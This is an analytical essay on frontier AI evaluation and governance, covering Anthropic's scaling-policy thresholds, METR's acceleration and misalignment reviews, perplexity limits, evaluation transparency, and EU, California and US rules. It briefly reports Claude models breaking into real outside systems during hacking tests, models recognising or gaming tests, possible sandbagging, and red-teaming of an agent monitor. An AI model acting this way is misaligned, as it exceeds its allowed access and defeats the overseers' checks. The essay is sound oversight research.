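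| New chemical and biological weapons | A model significantly helps, for example, moderately resourced teams with expert support to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. | A model can take the place of scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team no longer has to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. The damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. | The new wording better tracks the danger that worries Anthropic. |

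Doubling the rate of AI progress is a demanding condition because progress compounds. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and training methods become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to nine times as much computing power. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, equivalent to 9 × 9, or 81, times as much computing power. Doubling every researcher's productivity might achieve much less, since experiments also need computing power and time.

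The new wording also specifies that progress must double relative to its previous pace. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 10 points a year. Research is now getting harder, so without AI's help the index would rise by only 6 points a year, but with AI's help it rises by 13. That is more than double the pace without AI, but only 1.3 times the previous pace. Anthropic doesn't count this as crossing the threshold. It wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, and in this example a continuing slowdown from other causes could keep offsetting AI's contribution. Under the July wording, the index would have to rise by at least 20 points a year.

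The weapons threshold is now harder to meet in one way and easier in another. A model has to replace a leading expert rather than just help significantly, but the weapon can be less destructive. Mowshowitz accepts the new wording on AI research but worries that the weapons threshold now covers only one route to disaster. A model that helped an existing expert team work ten times as fast might not meet the threshold.

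The research change took effect on 8 July 2026. In the Risk Report, Anthropic assessed its models as of 15 July and concluded that they had not met the new threshold. There is no evidence that it changed the wording to reach that conclusion, and the clarification is reasonable. But the same people wrote the rule and judged a close case under it within days of each other.

### Evidence used once the tests saturated

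When models pass nearly all the tests of research skill, a company has to judge them by other evidence. Anthropic has surveyed its staff, and in one survey the heaviest users of a new model estimated that it had multiplied their productivity by a median of two and an average of more than three. Such estimates deserve little weight. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but their tasks had taken 19 per cent longer with AI.

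METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic had used this kind of evidence in its February Risk Report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR relied partly on its own tests and on the absence, months after the model's release, of any public report that it had automated a whole field. The absence of such reports can only be observed after release, so it can't inform a decision about whether to release the model.

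Companies can also count what their researchers produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. AFP's *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves* (2026) reports that Claude led more than a quarter of the company's research and development work. The tasks Claude leads may be routine, so this figure doesn't show how much faster the company progresses.

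For the August report, Anthropic also used a harder test, CoBench, in which models have to find the root cause of problems that its staff had already solved. Anthropic treated a score of 85 per cent as a sign that a model could fully replace its researchers, which is the nearest thing in the report to a trigger score. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent, Claude Mythos Preview 54.8 and an unreleased model called Model 2 62.8. However, Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. This lowers all the scores, but probably lowers Mythos Preview's the most, so the comparison exaggerates Model 2's lead over it. The test also doesn't measure how well a model can decide which problems to work on.

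The most relevant evidence was an estimate of how much AI had sped up research overall. In the public report, Anthropic said that the speedup was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. The central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That complaint is fair, because the estimate was too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to show whether the threshold had been crossed.

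### METR's measurement of acceleration

METR published its own estimate on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had relied on Anthropic's document alone.

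METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by the true figure being 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

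That interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lewis's objection to capability indices also applies here, since nobody has shown that each point represents the same amount of progress.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Including Anthropic's recent internal models had the opposite effect, raising the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so outsiders working from public data would have measured less acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one sudden jump with no lasting change of pace.

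METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, rather than 1.9 times. METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

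METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check most of the strongest evidence for them and have to rely on METR's judgement. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

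### Had the threshold been crossed?

People who read the same evidence disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had stated in a filing before selling shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's assessment that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

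The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic can't rule out that progress has doubled. Under the 2025 policy, that uncertainty would have been enough for Anthropic to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it determines that progress has doubled or expects it to, which leaves unclear cases to its judgement. The same measurement could therefore have led to different actions in 2025 and 2026.

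The answer also has fewer consequences than before. Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to an outside review of any Risk Report that it has significantly redacted. Anthropic also plans to have certain protections in place by then, including records of all critical AI development that it can search for sabotage. But it has not promised to stop training or releasing models, except under the conditions about competitors. Anthropic regards a doubling of progress as an early warning. It is more concerned about a year in which research by AI systems has the same effect as multiplying computing power by between a thousand and ten billion, compared with 81 in its example of doubled progress.

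### What triggers action at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, reaching a preset score on some automated tests indicates that a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal group of safety advisers then decides whether it has, if necessary after deeper tests such as trials with people. If a model reaches the "High" level, for instance by giving novices meaningful help with known biological weapons, OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

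The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework puts more weight on early warning. The company sets alert thresholds on its tests below the ability level it considers critical, so that it has time to respond before the next round of testing. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses it more closely and prepares a response. If the model has reached the critical level, the company must make a written case that its safeguards are adequate before a general release. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but sped up its work on safeguards.

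In both frameworks, a score leads to a closer look, and company staff then judge whether safeguards are needed. Anthropic's current policy has no fixed scores and starts with the staff's judgement. Google DeepMind's design makes the best use of tests that can't give a definite answer, because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing and preparation.

The companies also set very different levels for the same danger. One of OpenAI's criteria for Critical ability in AI research is making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining this for several months. An acceleration of 1.9 times is close to Anthropic's threshold but far from OpenAI's criterion. Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its promises depend on competitors, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

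### A shared limit, measured in perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This addresses Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, because every company that agreed would face the same limit. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

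Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/128, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 128, or about 3.4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

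Perplexity takes little compute, needs no human graders, and gives a continuous score instead of a pass or fail. Companies can also calculate it before training a model to follow instructions. But they would have to agree on the text, keep it out of the training data, and allow for differences in how models divide text into tokens. Suppose model A divides a passage into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, while model B divides it into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 12. A gives the whole passage a probability of 8⁻²⁵⁰, or 2⁻⁷⁵⁰, and B gives it 12⁻²⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁷¹⁷. B predicts the passage better despite its higher perplexity, so a fair limit would have to use a score per character rather than per token.

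Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, for example, larger token budgets greatly lengthened time horizons, although the models, and therefore their perplexity, stayed the same.

Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A company whose model had reached the limit could stop improving the model's predictions and use reinforcement learning to make the model better at research or hacking. The score would stay within the limit while the danger grew. Similarly, the heart drugs improved patients' heartbeats without saving their lives.

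Anthropic had already faced this problem in its own policy. In 2025, the policy required a full round of tests whenever a model had gained the equivalent of a fourfold increase in computing power. It also required one after six months of further training and better elicitation, a period set in calendar time because Anthropic had no metric for those improvements. A perplexity limit would need a similar second rule. A large drop in perplexity would still be a good reason to test a model more thoroughly, but unchanged perplexity is a poor basis for concluding that a model is safe.

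### Measurement, wording and incentives

These cases involve problems of measurement, wording and incentives, and better evaluations would solve only some of them. If there were a perfect measure of AI progress, estimates of Anthropic's acceleration would no longer range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. A similar measure for biological weapons would show Anthropic which side of its threshold a model is on, without waiting for a laboratory trial that finishes after the next model is released.

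The measure would still have to be applied to a rule, and the rules are unclear in places. Version 3.4 refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" without specifying whose. The choice makes a large difference, since METR's estimate is 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 when it includes everyone's. Anthropic also has to compare progress with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, which is hypothetical and cannot be measured. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". Testing a draft on invented cases, like the index that rises by 13 points instead of 10, would expose many such gaps before the rule is applied to a real model.

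Incentives are the hardest problem to fix. Anthropic writes its thresholds, judges whether its models have crossed them, and decides how much of the evidence outsiders may see. It also grades its own safety goals. In October 2026, it reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of a goal on extreme security, for which it had built a prototype. Its competitors face the same pressures, and a company that interprets its commitments more strictly than they do may lose customers without making the world safer.

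Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a model is about to cross a threshold. A company could adopt a simple version of this by applying a looser threshold only to models it starts training after the change. Current models would stay under the old threshold, much as researchers who register a study in advance can't change the plan to suit results they have already seen. A company could still abandon its policy altogether, but loosening a threshold for convenience would be slower and easier to notice.

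## Who can check an evaluation, and what do laws and standards require?

Suppose the company in the hacking example announces that its model scored 49.5 per cent, just below the level that would have delayed the release. The model's real score was 52 per cent, but staff discarded ten of its successes as technical faults. An outsider could not tell this from the published score and would need to see the material behind it.

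| Material | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| The dated plan | Whether the company changed the exclusions, the scoring or the threshold after seeing results |
| The tasks, or a random sample of them | Whether they resemble real break-ins, and whether the scoring program accepts correct solutions |
| The settings, such as the model version, prompts, tools, token budget and active safeguards | Whether the company tried hard enough to get the model to succeed |
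| The raw transcripts | Whether the model refused, cheated or ran into faulty software |
| Access to the model | Whether a second run gives a similar score, and whether a better set-up raises it |

A sample of the transcripts is often enough. An outsider who reads 50 drawn at random from the 200 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the ten discarded successes. The outsider has to draw the sample, because a company that chose the transcripts could leave out those ten.

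*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), adds that evaluators should explain why they developed a test and in which contexts its results apply. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internal workings, known as "white-box" access. A deceptive model that recognises tests could look harmless to anyone who sees only its outputs.

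Companies can't publish all of this, because public tasks leak into training data and some transcripts would help attackers. Sometimes the developer shouldn't see the material either. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that hid an evaluator's test prompts from Google, so the prompts couldn't leak to the company during the test.

### What three developers published

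STREAM is a checklist of what a developer's report should include about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts judged each criterion independently. All three researchers then settled disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

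Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, but no single report came close to meeting 16. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. The reports had different gaps. On a virology test that all three companies used, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the scores of human experts.

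Missing details changed what readers could conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on the virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. When the test's developer, SecureBio, required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. The easier format probably hid the improvement.

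None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question or a full account of elicitation, and none specified concretely what result would have overturned the company's conclusion. The last omission is the most serious because readers can't tell whether any score would have led the company to call its model dangerous. STREAM also covers whether the company preregistered what would overturn its conclusion.

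McCaslin helped to write STREAM, so this is partly a comparison with the researchers' own standard. They also chose three of the most detailed reports available, so typical reporting at the time was probably worse. The reports came out before STREAM, which makes them a baseline for judging later reports but weak evidence about those of late 2026.

### Evaluation Cards

STREAM relies on developers to fill in a checklist, and few have adopted such forms. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects the information automatically from existing databases, benchmark papers and software repositories. The system links each score to the exact test behind it. For example, it traces GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" to a particular 500-question version of that benchmark, one subset of its questions and one scoring rule.

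The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. In 96.5 per cent of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or the limit on output length. The median benchmark had only 10.7 per cent of the documentation the system looks for. Some of these gaps may be failures of the automatic collection, so the figures are a better guide to what a reader can easily find than to what evaluators recorded.

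Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the system's 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases. Different settings could explain many of these disagreements, but readers can't check that when the settings aren't reported.

The framework behind the cards draws on 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who produce or use evaluations. It covers plans made before a run, including preregistration, the test protocol, the scoring rules and which questions to hold back. But the cards include only items likely to appear in published documents. Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a run to linked registries, because fields that evaluators have to fill in by hand would discourage adoption.

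That is a reasonable trade-off for a system of this size, but a card can then look complete even when nobody fixed the analysis in advance. A company that uses a card to support a release decision should therefore link it to a dated plan that includes the decision rule.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Published documents can't settle disputes about evidence that companies keep secret. In October 2026, Anthropic began to give six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, including company equipment, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so outsiders should examine it and publish their conclusions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

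| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of misalignment risk at Anthropic, under older terms | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review. |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions. |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | More limited rights to publish |
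| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Within a scope agreed with each | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. |

A company that can't veto a report can still remove much of its best evidence, as Anthropic did with the November assessment of how much AI had sped up its research. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than undisclosed redactions.

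Redactions are sometimes less extensive. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

### METR's review of misalignment risk

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. To support this, it claimed that its models probably lacked strong abilities to act unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if a model did misbehave.

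METR's best guess in October was that the risk was indeed low. But Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the models' training or the safeguards around them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR therefore agreed with the conclusion but accepted little of the argument for it. An argument from limited capabilities also gets weaker as models improve. If future models can act unnoticed, Anthropic will need to rely on its evidence about training and safeguards, which METR found too weak.

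Doubt about detection also makes the finding less reassuring, because a method that rarely reports a high risk may report a low one even for a dangerous model. Suppose, using invented figures, that methods like Anthropic's would report a low risk for 90 per cent of safe models and 70 per cent of dangerous ones. A finding of low risk would then reduce a 5 per cent probability of danger only to 3.9 per cent.

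The review was relatively light, since METR had only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review but redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments, none of which altered its conclusions. METR came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because the internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

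### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make outside evaluations useful, now that leading companies have promised to give evaluators access. The title's distinction is sound, because an evaluator with every internal document still has to find a test that would give different results for a safe model and a dangerous one. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, similarly says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

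Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science can support them. An auditor needs definite claims to check, and companies rarely make claims about loss of control that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on tests of such behaviour only because it learned in training to pass them.

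Others doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that its social ties to AI companies would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties of this kind and that it shares a research centre with employees of AI labs.

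The objection about authority is the strongest of these. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic granted METR's access voluntarily. Lack of staff is easier to fix, and in August 2026 METR announced that it had secured about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. Social ties are a reason to use several evaluators, as OpenAI has done, and to publish enough evidence for others to dispute their findings.

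There is still a good case for access as a first step, because it has already uncovered problems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected the models to it. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as severe.

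Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, because it had to prepare records for METR, an outsider. OpenAI and Meta had also reported such incidents, and Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified them. Access has also helped outsiders test safeguards. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses.

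Giving evaluators access also creates security risks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is attractive to attackers, so companies have some reason to limit what information leaves their systems. This risk justifies keeping transcripts on company machines more than it justifies hiding the evaluator's conclusions.

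### What Europe and California require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they meet the Act's requirements.

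The code requires signatories to make their evaluations scientifically rigorous, which includes showing that results are valid and reproducible. They must put enough effort into elicitation to match the attackers they are worried about, and reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. They must also define measurable levels of risk in terms of model capabilities and leave a safety margin. For most new models, they must bring in qualified outside evaluators. The exceptions are models similar to ones already shown to be safe and cases where a company can't find suitable evaluators.

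A signatory must also send the EU's AI Office a report with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show what a test looks like, but they are a weak check on its results. In the hacking example, five random transcripts out of 200 would have only a 23 per cent chance of including any of the ten discarded successes. The AI Office can ask for more. The public may see only a summary of the report, so the code helps regulators more than it helps independent researchers.

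California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, leaves the choice of methods to companies. Companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it uses outside evaluators. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

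SB 53 mainly makes a company's own promises enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require any particular test, trigger score or outside evaluation. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

This approach gives companies a reason to promise less in the documents it covers. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that this framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

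MINT Research links Illinois's new law, SB 315, to a move towards making auditors' access to non-public information a legal requirement. AVERI, an auditing organisation that endorsed the bill, has proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies.

### NIST's guidance and the bills in Congress

No US federal law sets standards for these evaluations. NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks, released as a draft in January 2026, is voluntary. It recommends that evaluators define their objective before choosing a benchmark and check that the benchmark suits it. It also recommends that they record how they ran the test, look for errors, estimate uncertainty, share enough detail for others to interpret the result, and limit their claims to what the test supports. Following these recommendations would fix many of the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found.

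The federal government also has a confidential framework for evaluating advanced models before release. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the group Protect Democracy sued to learn what the framework contains and obtained 132 pages of records, which revealed very little. Secrecy may be necessary for test questions, but it is much harder to justify for the rules that determine what happens after a test. Outsiders can't check whether the government has applied a rule consistently if they don't know the rule.

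In early December 2026, the news site Transformer described three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would add to existing requirements:

- The FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, has no binding federal safety standards. An August opinion article in Fortune (2026) had supported the bill because its outside experts would judge whether companies' frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. It also expected the bill to create a market for independent verification.
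- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The proposal for government evaluators most directly addresses Gyges's objection about authority, because a company couldn't withdraw their access. It doesn't address Cotra's objection, since government staff would rely on the same unsettled methods as METR. Under the MONITOR Act, that weakness would affect every release. Officials would have to decide what evidence is enough for approval from the same ambiguous results that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy.

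### Is the field ready for legal thresholds?

Existing laws mostly do not use test scores to determine which models they cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. Lawmakers can define these limits precisely, and companies can calculate whether a model will exceed them before it is finished. But the amount of computing used in training is a crude proxy for danger, and a threshold based on capabilities would be closer to what people worry about.

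Such a trigger would be difficult to write into a statute today. GPT-5's time horizon falls above or below a three-hour limit depending on which version of METR's tasks evaluators use. Many benchmarks saturate within months, while legislators may need years to amend a law. Gasser et al. (2026) warn in *AI's Measurement Trap* that people optimise for a metric once it becomes a target, and that models can now recognise tests and even their purpose. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) add that the companies selling AI help design the evaluations that governments may use to judge it. A legal threshold could therefore give official approval to a test that suits the industry.

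Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls for standardised safety benchmarks that anyone can inspect. Taylor, who set up the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, is right that secret tests are hard to trust. But developers can train on the questions if those are public too. A public method with hidden questions, drawn at random by an independent body, would keep most of the benefit of openness.

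Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding very strong evidence before regulating can lead governments to neglect serious risks. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s benefited from calls for more evidence. Casper and colleagues propose starting with rules that help governments find and study risks. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that US public law on performance measurement and procurement already authorizes more rigorous, ongoing evaluation, so some of this work could begin without a new statute.

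These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a law can regulate how companies test without fixing a score. Legislators could require a dated plan, a stated decision rule, random samples of transcripts and a check that the test detects the ability in a model known to have it. Companies can do all of this with current methods, and their records would help show which thresholds work. A regulator could then set the thresholds and revise them between rounds of testing, applying new ones only to later models.

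It is harder to decide what the law should do when a result is unclear. If the regulator has to prove danger, poor tests favour the company, which then has little reason to improve them. Requiring the company to rule out danger gives it a strong reason to fund better tests, because unclear results then count against it. But that rule could block useful models for years if nobody can build a test good enough to clear them, so it is easier to defend for a few catastrophic risks than for AI in general.
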